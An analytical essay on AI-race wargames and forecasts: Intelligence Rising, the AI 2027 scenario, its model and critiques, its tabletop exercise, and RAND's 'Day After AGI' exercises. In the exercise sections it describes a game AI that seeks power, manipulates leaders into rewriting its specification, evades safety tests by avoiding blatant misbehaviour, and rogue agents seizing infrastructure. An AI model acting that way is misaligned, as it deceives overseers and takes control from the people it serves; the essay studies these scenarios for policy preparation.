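In 2025, Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Alexander Saeri published *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* in the journal *Futures*. The paper draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher designed the game and facilitated every session, sometimes together.

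The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recording the main events and how strongly themes such as espionage or military threats had featured, but they did so for 17 of the 43. Saeri, the only author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of his own forms. Each facilitator separately listed what he thought policymakers should know, what kept happening in the games, and how his own views had changed. The three then sorted their answers into groups together. They had been sharing their observations for years, so the lists were not fully independent.

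The evidence is therefore mostly what three people remember. The article describes events as happening in "most games" or "quite a few", but it seldom gives exact counts and includes no totals from the forms.

Five of the games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. University courses, student groups, think tanks, training programmes, four AI companies and two insurers arranged the other 38, usually for 8 to 12 people. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Twenty-one games were in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and none in China. CSER particularly wants the game to reach government policy teams, but the list of clients has no category for governments.

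### What kept happening

When research was public, the companies nearly always raced. They spent much of the early game telling governments how important safety was, and near the end they cut corners on it or tried to get governments to pay for it. Before a team deployed a transformative AI, the facilitator almost always asked whether it wanted to wait. According to the facilitators, no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players came from backgrounds where such concerns are common.

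The Chinese team in the online game above did spend years checking its system before deploying it, but it had already beaten every other team and had no rival to fear. Some teams also agreed to pause research before anyone reached the top of the tree, and the facilitators say that such pauses often prevented a catastrophe. So players could hold back early or after they had won, but did not when they were one roll from winning and another team might win first.

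In quite a few games, the side that was behind in technology attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. The attacks included cyber operations and conventional wars, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. War never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to hurry.

Teams often lied. They secretly stole research while publicly criticising others for doing the same, and in the few games with a treaty to slow down or build the AI jointly, at least one party usually cheated. China and its company tended to act as one team, sitting around the same table without anyone telling them to. American companies were more likely to hide things from their government. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to seize the Taiwanese factories that make most advanced chips.

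Less predictably, one bloc often led in AI research late in a game while the other led in cyber power, so the second could steal the first's work on the last turn and take the lead. The facilitators also came to think that building up cyber power could be more dangerous than building up armies. Their argument, which anyone can examine without having played, is that cyber power, unlike armies, could grow in secret, and that people seemed to feel using it broke fewer norms.

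### How much of this the rules produced

Several of the other patterns are close to restatements of the rules.

| What the facilitators saw | What the rules or the facilitator contributed |
|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | The designers made sure they would, unless governments act early |
| Governments neglect long-term AI policy | Each has two actions for every two years |
| China coordinates with its companies better | An American attempt to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks |
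| Last-minute negotiations fail | A round lasts about half an hour |
| Several teams deploying at once ends badly | Each rolls for safety, and one failure ruins the outcome for all |

Each government can take only two actions per round, so a government that wants to pass a safety law, answer a cyberattack and prepare for an election has to drop one of them. Real governments are also short of attention, which the designers meant the limit to represent. But the designers chose the number two, and a game that allowed five actions might produce governments that look far more competent.

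In the last row of the table, if each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, one deployment goes well 80 percent of the time, two both go well 64 percent of the time, and three all go well 51 percent of the time. People disagree about whether a second unsafe AI system would be as bad as the first, or whether a safe one could contain it, but the rule fixes the answer before play begins.

The attacks by the runner-up had the largest effect on the facilitators. In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. Suppose a rival is about to deploy an AI that is 80 percent likely to be safe. If the team that is behind attacks, it has a 20 percent chance of winning, and otherwise everyone loses. A team that cares only about winning should attack, because waiting gives it no chance of winning. If it considers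 a rival's safe victory half as good as its own, it should wait, because waiting is worth 0.4 and attacking only 0.2. The victory conditions push players towards caring only about winning, which is an enmity of 1 in Armstrong's race model.

One player on the American team in the online game noticed that the teams could not all win together. The player's early wish to cooperate therefore came from personal taste, since the game did not reward it. The player realised only later that another team's victory would be better than everyone losing.

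Facilitators also influence the story directly. In the same game, the person playing China had considered only anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet until Gruetzemacher mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. The player then chose to attack, but might never have considered it without the hint. Another facilitator might have said nothing, or warned that the world would be appalled.

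The *Futures* article acknowledges that facilitators who helped design the game are "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions", and it asks other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the results. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some outside support for a link between falling behind and recklessness. In that experiment, paired strangers each ran a company and chose in every round whether to develop its technology safely or unsafely, with no facilitator to influence them. But this race also had a single winner, because whoever had taken the most steps by the end won technological supremacy, and the players could cut corners but could not start a war.

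The refusal to delay deployment holds up better under the test than the other patterns. The rules penalized waiting but allowed it, and the facilitator explicitly offered it as an option. Players who knew the arguments for caution still turned it down. This is weak evidence about what Alphabet would do, because a company's directors would have to live with a failed deployment after the four hours a game lasts. But it does suggest that caring about safety does little to restrain people in a race with only one winner.

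The designers of Intelligence Rising made humanity's survival depend on a die roll, and the facilitator typically still rolled even after a successful treaty and years of safety work. After describing how most races ended, Gruetzemacher and his co-authors say that humanity's survival came down to a roll and that "we should all find" this unacceptable, but it came down to a roll because of the game's design. The die is a fair way to represent the designers' uncertainty about whether alignment will work, but watching it land 43 times can't change that uncertainty.

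Press coverage can leave out these qualifications. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) opened by saying that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. The project can illustrate that alarm, and perhaps explain it very well, but can't validate it, because its designers built a race into the game.

### A deliberately fast clock

The designers also made AI advance faster than their own median forecast, because they wanted players to leave thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected. They had a practical reason too, which was that players couldn't convincingly play a US president in 2070, so the transformation had to arrive while politics was still recognisable. Avin and colleagues added that a dramatic setting holds people's attention, and that decision-makers ought to prepare for such changes if they might come within decades. They acknowledged that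 experts disagreed widely about the timing and said they pointed out the game's bias towards fast progress in every debrief.

The players experienced a fast future because somebody had decided that they should. On its face, this is a serious objection to treating any change in their timelines as learning.

The facilitators reply that the game's fast pace was closer to the truth than their forecasts were. When they designed the game in 2019 and 2020, they did not mean to persuade anyone that its pace was accurate, but by 2024 they found, to their "chagrin", that it had been surprisingly accurate. They also point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI progress on the benchmark and computing questions due to be answered in 2024 or 2025.

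That counts in the game's favour, since someone who left a session in 2021 expecting faster progress had moved in the right direction. But players would have moved the same way if AI had stalled, because nothing in the session depended on how fast AI was advancing. They were right because the designers' exaggeration happened to match events. The debrief could justify their change of view if it prompts them to look at the evidence on timing.

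The facilitators guessed well about speed, but other parts of the game's design were less accurate. They admit that they built it around giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, with start-ups appearing only as occasional shocks, while small start-ups went on to lead much of the development. They had picked Microsoft mainly for its billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, but had not expected the growing role of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They had expected the rise of companies promoting open models, but say that this too is difficult to model.

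### How the facilitators changed their minds

All three became much more worried about war. They had repeatedly watched the side that was behind decide an attack was justified, and they came to fear that a real state would do the same if it saw a rival about to deploy a transformative AI. They reason that such an AI might give its owner a decisive advantage, so other states could see its deployment as a threat to their existence unless a treaty protected their independence.

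This reasoning doesn't depend on the game, so readers can judge it on its own. The frequency of the attacks, however, reflects the victory conditions, the players' knowledge that the game was ending, and sometimes the facilitator's advice. These three spent almost 200 hours in a game where somebody is always about to build transformative AI, so some of their added fear may come from the familiarity that Levine warned about.

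Over the years, the people who ran the games also became more accepting of China winning the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed that Western states would keep their autonomy. They say losing on those terms is far better than a global catastrophe. This change is more surprising than their first, because they live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values.

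Most people with ordinary Western values would agree with that comparison if they heard it. The facilitators had probably believed it all along but never had to apply it until the games, where they saw good safety work come to nothing when the losing side started a war. A toy model can produce the same kind of change.

They also report that the teams playing China were at least as careful about safety as those playing the United States, and that a Chinese victory often went with low technical risk. This should carry very little weight as evidence about China, because it shows how people interested in AI safety act when they play a government. Most of the players were American or European, and the facilitators found them less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. The person who played China in the online game thought real Chinese politicians would care more than he had about keeping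 their positions at home, and less about their country's reputation abroad.

Finally, all three say they feel the uncertainty of the subject more strongly than before. They swing between optimism and pessimism, and have more respect for chance. They cite Cold War cases such as that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose decision probably helped to prevent a nuclear war. His case is much better evidence for the role of luck than any number of dice rolls in a game. But all three have become very sure that the world in 10 or 20 years will be dramatically different from today's, for better or worse. The games may have contributed to this belief, since every one was set in a world like that, but the real world was also changing dramatically during the years they ran them.

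The game's effect on their views is hard to separate from other influences in those years. ChatGPT came out in the middle of the period, chips became a matter of foreign policy, and all three men also worked on AI risk outside the games. Nobody recorded their opinions in 2020 to compare with those of 2024. They say their sense of how fast AI could move may come partly from their other research.

Some of the changes led to practical conclusions. The facilitators now doubt that giving information to governments and companies will be enough, and think that people who want safer AI should try to change the incentives those organisations face. They also think that somebody must pay for shared safety research, even if others benefit without paying. They want treaties that protect each side's independence after transformative AI arrives, but admit that nobody knows how to guarantee that the winner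 would keep its word. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to run the game for the Trump administration to help it see the need for some coordination on AI development, a lesson he had already drawn from the game himself.

### What happened to the players

The facilitators' impression is that the game can change players' beliefs a great deal, which they had not expected when they started running it. Players became more willing to talk about transformative AI as a real possibility. They learned that good intentions can fail when other people have their own plans, and came to see how much cybersecurity and computing power matter. Many who had been confident about how AI would develop became less so.

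Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the first rounds, and about catastrophe in later ones. The facilitators take this as a sign that the game broadens people's perspectives. It may, but the later technologies on the game's technology tree are more dangerous, so any attentive player's worries would shift in the same way. The game evidently doesn't persuade people of everything it contains. Throughout, players often refused to believe that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, even though the East India Company is a partial precedent.

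All of this comes from conversations during and just after the games, when the experience is freshest and the person asking is the one who ran the game. The facilitators acknowledge this and promised a separate study based on surveys and interviews. CSER also says that players fill in surveys before and after a game, and that publications using them will appear "shortly". As of December 2026, no such study seems to have come out. Measuring the effect this way is feasible. *The effects of serious gaming on risk perceptions of climate tipping points* used surveys before and after a climate role-play, and found that the danger felt more real and closer to the players afterwards.

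Until the study appears, the players' own write-ups are the best substitute, though the players who publish one are probably those the game affected most. The player on the American team was unnerved by how easily the wish to cooperate had given way to a slim chance of winning. When Alphabet unexpectedly went for AGI, the team had already used both its actions and had about two minutes to think of a response. The player thought of sending in the army only when it was too late. Afterwards the player felt, for the first time, how a mistake made in a couple of minutes might cause a disaster.

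The person playing China learned something different. While hurriedly copying out a treaty, he had left out China's promise not to hack anyone, and the American team signed without noticing. He concluded that a government that looks cooperative while quietly gathering power can outmaneuver one that is open about its good intentions. A diplomat could guard against this specific weakness in negotiation by reading the final draft. The lesson of the two minutes is harder to apply outside the game, because a real president facing the same news would have advisers and probably more than one chance to act.

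The player from the American team asked for a version of the game in which all the teams could win together. Running it would also test the facilitators' fear of war. If the side that was behind still attacked as often, they would have better grounds for that fear, and if the attacks mostly stopped, they would know that the scoring had caused them.

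## The AI 2027 forecast and its tabletop exercise

The designers of Intelligence Rising knew that AI advanced faster in their game than they expected it to in reality. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, runs a tabletop exercise at a pace it has defended as a serious possibility. The pace comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario written in dated instalments. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and produce superhuman AI by the end of the year. The story then splits into a disastrous "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks.

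The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but all their medians were later because AI might also take decades longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. They kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile.

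### Extending the trend

The scenario's date depends on when AI can do the programming at a leading AI company. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human engineer on 5 percent of its computing power.

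Their simpler model extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 80 percent of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in early 2025.

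According to METR, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They had doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, but that rate was based on only a few systems. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as their central estimate of the doubling time. They disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic thought a month and a half of work would be enough. Lifland thought the real requirement was about six months. He also thought METR's tests were so much easier than real work that a system would have to score ten years on them to meet it.

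They also considered whether the doubling time would change. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that it would stay constant, a 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last, and a 10 percent chance that each would take 10 percent more. Jurkovic gave the same three outcomes 50, 40 and 10 percent. They thought doublings might get easier partly because of the recent speed-up and partly because of an intuition about people. Someone who can manage a one-month project has most of the skills needed for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two may require more new skills.

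The model then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems internally than they have released. It also assumes that progress speeds up as AI starts to help with the research. The model runs thousands of times, each time with values drawn at random from the forecasters' ranges. With Lifland's numbers, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

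Lifland put more weight on a second model. It starts from the date when AI does as well as the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the months needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. He estimated, for example, six months for AI to learn to work without constant feedback and three months for it to handle large codebases. This model gave a median of December 2028. After adjusting for factors the models left out, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch arrived at 2033.

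### A series that reaches infinity

The option in which doublings speed up has an odd property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time, the second takes 4.05 months, the third about 3.65, and so on. Call the total time for infinitely many doublings *S*:

*S* = 4.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 + 0.9² × 4.5 + …

The terms after the first add up to 0.9 times the whole series, so *S* = 4.5 + 0.9*S*. *S* is then 45 months, ten times the first doubling period, so the time horizon becomes infinite 45 months after March 2025, in December 2028. The table shows how long each option takes to reach various horizons, before any of the model's other adjustments.

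| Horizon needed (in working time) | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Months, if each takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 | 41 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. This disagreement moves the date by more than two years if doublings take a constant time, but by only eight months if they speed up. In that case, the current ability of AI hardly matters either. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would have been 60 billion times shorter. With the same doubling periods, AI would still reach a ten-year horizon before the end of 2028, only about eight months later.

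The date when the modelled time horizon becomes infinite depends on how long the first doubling takes and how much shorter each later doubling is. The length of the first doubling has some basis in METR's measurements, but the rate of shortening came from judgement, and the original model included no range for it. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in September 2032, and at 15 percent it would do so in September 2027.

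The first year of data could not have shown which option was right. After ten months, the constant option gives a horizon of about 70 minutes and the accelerating one about 78, a difference far too small to detect with METR's method. After two years, the horizons are about 10 hours and 38 hours, but by then, if the accelerating option is correct, a superhuman coder is only months away by Jurkovic's standard.

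### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes online as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Titotal argued that little evidence supported the accelerating curve and that many other curves fit METR's data as well, and fitted two of them with three parameters each. The two were almost indistinguishable on past data, but by 2030 one had reached infinity, while the other gave a horizon of only a few months.

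Titotal also ran the model backwards to check it against the recent past. The model implied that help from AI made AI progress 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was between 3 and 30 percent.

The cause was a mistake in the code. In a typical run, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once there is a superhuman coder. The authors meant the extra speed (0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end) to grow exponentially, which would make the multiplier 1.87 at the halfway point. The code applied the exponential growth to the whole multiplier instead, which made it 3.06. That error alone brought the median forward by about nine months.

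The second model had a different problem. A curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores in its write-up showed AI matching the best humans in 2026, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's dates ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. The fitted curve also assumed that AI scores would level off at around 2.0, well above the best humans' 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the human score.

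The group paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepted the coding error and several smaller points. These corrections, Johnson's suggestions, and a few of the group's own improvements moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 percent.

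The group stood by the accelerating curve, and Lifland now thought that 45 percent had been too low. His main argument was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, because there is no length at which it starts to fail. If AI gets there in a finite time, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. METR's researchers had made the same argument.

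This shows that the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible, but not that the bend had begun at 15 minutes or that doublings shorten by a tenth each time. Lifland checked the second point against his own intuitions by estimating how hard various doublings would be before he worked out what his answers implied. He estimated that each doubling would be about 7 percent easier than the one before between hours and weeks, and about 30 percent easier between weeks and years. By his own account, then, the curve in the model was too steep at first and too shallow later. He tried other formulas but found none as simple that fitted better, and kept the old one with a typical figure of 8 percent.

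The group had a better answer to the point about nanoseconds, which was that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Anyone who starts from a less capable AI should therefore also assume slower doublings, which shifts the whole curve to the right. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 16 years for its next doubling and more than 160 years to reach an infinite horizon. This makes the model coherent, though the date still depends on the assumed rate.

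Titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions based on a model with neither strong theory nor empirical testing behind it. Lifland replied that nobody can avoid making decisions that depend on how soon AI will change things. A person choosing whether to go to law school is betting on when AI will change legal work, and ignoring the question amounts to betting that it won't be soon. He thinks intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

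That is right when a model makes people check their intuitions. Here, the group had formed its views on timing and mostly finished the scenario before METR published its trend, so the simpler model could not have been the source of the date. The model was still worth publishing, because it let titotal find a nine-month error that could not have been found in a hunch. But readers who saw the charts and assumed the date had been calculated were mistaken. A disclaimer added in December 2025 acknowledges that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

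### The forecast against events

The group released a new model at the end of 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new model's improvements moved the median forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later, mostly because the model represented AI's effect on research differently.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published a few weeks later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened so far. They found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify, and they raised that figure to about 75 percent in July. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were well behind.

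METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had used to illustrate the prediction on the website. Titotal had already discovered that this curve did not come from the model. Anyone who judged the forecast by the curve would have thought it was failing, even though it was on track according to the model.

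Progress fell furthest short of the forecast in how much AI was speeding up AI research, which drives everything in the scenario after early 2027. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, this speedup had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level, and that the 65 percent figure relied heavily on measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

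The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo (2026) reported new medians for an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. His own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's newer data suggested a doubling time of about four months. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

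By August the group was moving away from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that the method had "huge weaknesses". They wrote that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder, and that disagreement over the curve's shape could lead to vastly different predictions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argued that doublings of the time horizon were already getting easier on easily checked software tasks, because an AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep going. On tasks that need more judgement, AIs still made mistakes that they did not recognise.

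Lifland and his co-authors now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. They assume that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals, so engineers who work 1.5 times as fast today would later work 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast. This measure is closer to what the forecast is about, but it often depends on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

Then, in November, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which had given it access to confidential information. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. This measure had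 been the furthest behind the AI 2027 forecast, and was now five months ahead of it.

Everyone in the group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company would rather rely on such a system than on the best human researchers in the world. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, which Lifland had expected in 2030 when he forecast it seven months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

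The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help competitors. METR also said much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Yet the assessment was the largest single reason the group changed its mind.

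Less than three months before the new forecast, the group's own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of so much acceleration by November, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. The group kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate, and these gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But if a model gives such a low probability to what actually happens, something in it is probably wrong, and the few remaining runs may have matched for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. It also used several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the forecast does not depend on the filtered runs.

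AI 2027's date looks much better in December 2026 than it did a year earlier. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasters' predictions over 18 months and found that superforecasters were the furthest behind and AI experts were also too slow. If the people who dismissed the scenario as too fast were like these forecasters, most of them have done worse than AI 2027. Titotal was confident that AI could not rapidly improve itself through better software alone, but METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

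None of this shows that the April 2025 model was sound. Its median came from code with a nine-month error, and correcting and improving the model moved the median away from 2027. If AI automates its own research next year, the credit should go to the judgement of people who took the possibility seriously before they modelled it.

### Playing from April 2027

The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise more than 30 times. Each session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players, according to the group's *About Us*, and past players include congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy.

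The organisers start there because they think it is the last point at which the scenario is close to a robust prediction. After that, governments may consider extreme measures, and extrapolating trends can't predict what they will choose. Most games end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a world war.

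In the session Adler attended, each half-hour round represented a few months, and one man played the entire AI safety community. AI 2027 determines how quickly AI advances in this exercise, and the players decide only how to respond, whereas in Intelligence Rising the pace depends on the teams' investments and dice rolls.

Adler played the AI, which his dice roll had made misaligned and which became more capable each round, including at training its successors. He saw from the start that the role was difficult because he was not a superintelligence, and his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. This could bias the game in humanity's favor. A facilitator who knows about the problem can compensate by letting a mediocre plan succeed, but nobody can say how much compensation is right.

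He said that the role gave him a perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. Games are well suited to providing this perspective. Most people who think about AI risk take the position of the humans trying to prevent it, but a player who has to win as the AI will look for weaknesses that a defender might overlook. The weaknesses found in a game may not exist in the real world.

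### Two games with different cautious governments

One player has compared two versions of the exercise. In the first, the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the worried and competent government, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily.

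The player attributes the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause, it gives up a race it would probably win, so China should accept almost any deal that leaves it a share of the future. When China proposes one, it has little to offer a leader willing to gamble. In the second game, China could not even get Brazil to back its proposal, because the Brazilians were afraid to oppose the United States.

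Each of the two games produced only one result, and the first game's result was almost built into its premise. A government that is able and determined to arrange a pause will usually get one, and a pause removes the main danger. The comparison is still useful because it shows how much depends on whether the leading country wants an agreement. Anyone hoping for an international agreement needs to estimate how likely that is, and can't do so by counting human wins in games whose designers assumed it.

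The second result may also depend on when the game starts. It began about nine months before superintelligence, which left China hardly any time. Kokotajlo thought China could have pushed for a deal more aggressively early on, and wanted to see someone try. A game that started two years earlier might have ended differently, even with the same governments.

The assumption about how persuasive AIs would be also had a large effect. The AIs gained control partly by influencing people, long before they were superhuman at it. Once AI advisers were good enough, every important leader needed one, and the AIs exploited any conflict between the humans. People under their influence even rewrote the document specifying how the AI should behave to match the AI's own values. But the player was not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the game. In a tabletop exercise, someone has to decide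 whether an AI's speech works, and if they are too generous to the AI, the humans can lose for reasons unrelated to their policies.

A reader of the comparison objected to a different simplification. Today, thousands of copies of the same AI pursue whatever goals their users give them, so the reader expected a future with an enormous number of AIs at odds with one another. The reply was that computing power is very unevenly spread. The game nominally had thousands or millions of factions, but the five largest controlled about 90 percent of the computing power and money, so it was reasonable to represent only a few. Both views are defensible, and the number of factions represented probably affects whether the AIs can cooperate against humanity.

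Some of what the player learned does not depend on who won. In the exercise, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, and Taiwan's chip factories suddenly became more important because their output was now a larger share of the world's computing power. If the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 3 a month, a month's output is 3 percent of the total. After strikes that destroy 70 units, it is 10 percent. The player realised that the same thing could happen without a war if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new kind of chip.

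The American companies' safety tests also failed to detect that the AI was seeking power. The tests checked for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided because it had some ethical limits. The player knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, since realistic test situations are hard to build.

Discoveries like these don't obviously need a long session. Another player found a 90-minute game about as instructive as a six-hour one.

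### From games to scenario and back

The exercise and the scenario shaped each other, so they are not independent sources. More than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say it draws on wargames as well as trends, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. Later exercises took their starting point and pace from the finished scenario.

This matters most for beliefs about speed. As with the fast clock in Intelligence Rising, a congressional staffer who watches AI go from superhuman coder to superintelligence in an afternoon has only seen the premise acted out. If the group then cited such games in support of its next scenario, it would be counting its own forecast twice. (Facilitators can also push results in the same direction.)

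This circularity is less of a problem for questions that the scenario leaves open. Players who did not help write it can still surprise its authors, for instance by finding an agreement that both governments would sign. The group could learn more by running some games with slower AI progress, because any pattern that still appeared would depend less on AI 2027's assumptions.

The group defends its methods by comparing them to military wargames about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict the course of a war but leave planners better prepared. The comparison is fair with respect to preparation. But the designers of those wargames know roughly how many ships and missiles each side has and how fast a ship sails, whereas the equivalent quantities in an AI exercise are still in dispute.

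Writing a scenario can also be useful when its forecast is wrong. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argued that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. For example, a story about a law that requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities to a regulator has to include who reads the report, what that person is allowed to do about it, and whether the company has already trained something stronger by the time anyone acts. An abstract argument for the law can leave out these details.

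In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave a related reason for writing the scenario in such detail. Vague statements are more likely to be true, but a specific hypothesis can be worth having even if it is unlikely, because it gives people something definite to examine. But vivid detail can also make an unlikely story feel probable.

Scenario scrutiny works better for finding faults than for approving plans. If nobody can write a convincing story in which a policy succeeds, the policy probably has a gap, but a convincing story may only reflect the writer's skill. The result also depends on the story's background assumptions, such as the pace of AI progress. A new international inspectorate that takes three years to set up is useless at AI 2027's pace but might be very useful at half that pace.

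One suggestion in a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog was that a plan could reasonably rely on the president acting irrationally, as long as its author argued that he probably would. The group has since published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, built around an international agreement. The game that the humans easily won had a similar scenario, which required an American government more cautious and more capable than the player expects to see.

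## Exercises for officials and AI companies

RAND has also built AI exercises for government officials, and they are simpler than Intelligence Rising or the AI 2027 game. The participants all play on the same team, and they have to advise the President on how to respond to a crisis that has already happened.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises use an older method called "The Day After". According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had already used it to study nuclear proliferation when, in 1995, they ran a simulated crisis over Saudi Arabia six times to explore what attacks on computer networks would mean for American strategy. By October 2025, RAND had held 52 sessions of the AI series, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, a member of the RAND team. According to RAND's *“Day After” AGI Games* page, there have now been hundreds of sessions.

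### Two hours as the President's advisers

A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. The 10 to 16 participants usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on events 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up and recommend a course of action. Then a second briefing changes the situation, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

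*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of one scenario. In the first briefing, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents, which do not communicate and whose goals are unknown, have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories.

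RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth session. The third session had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

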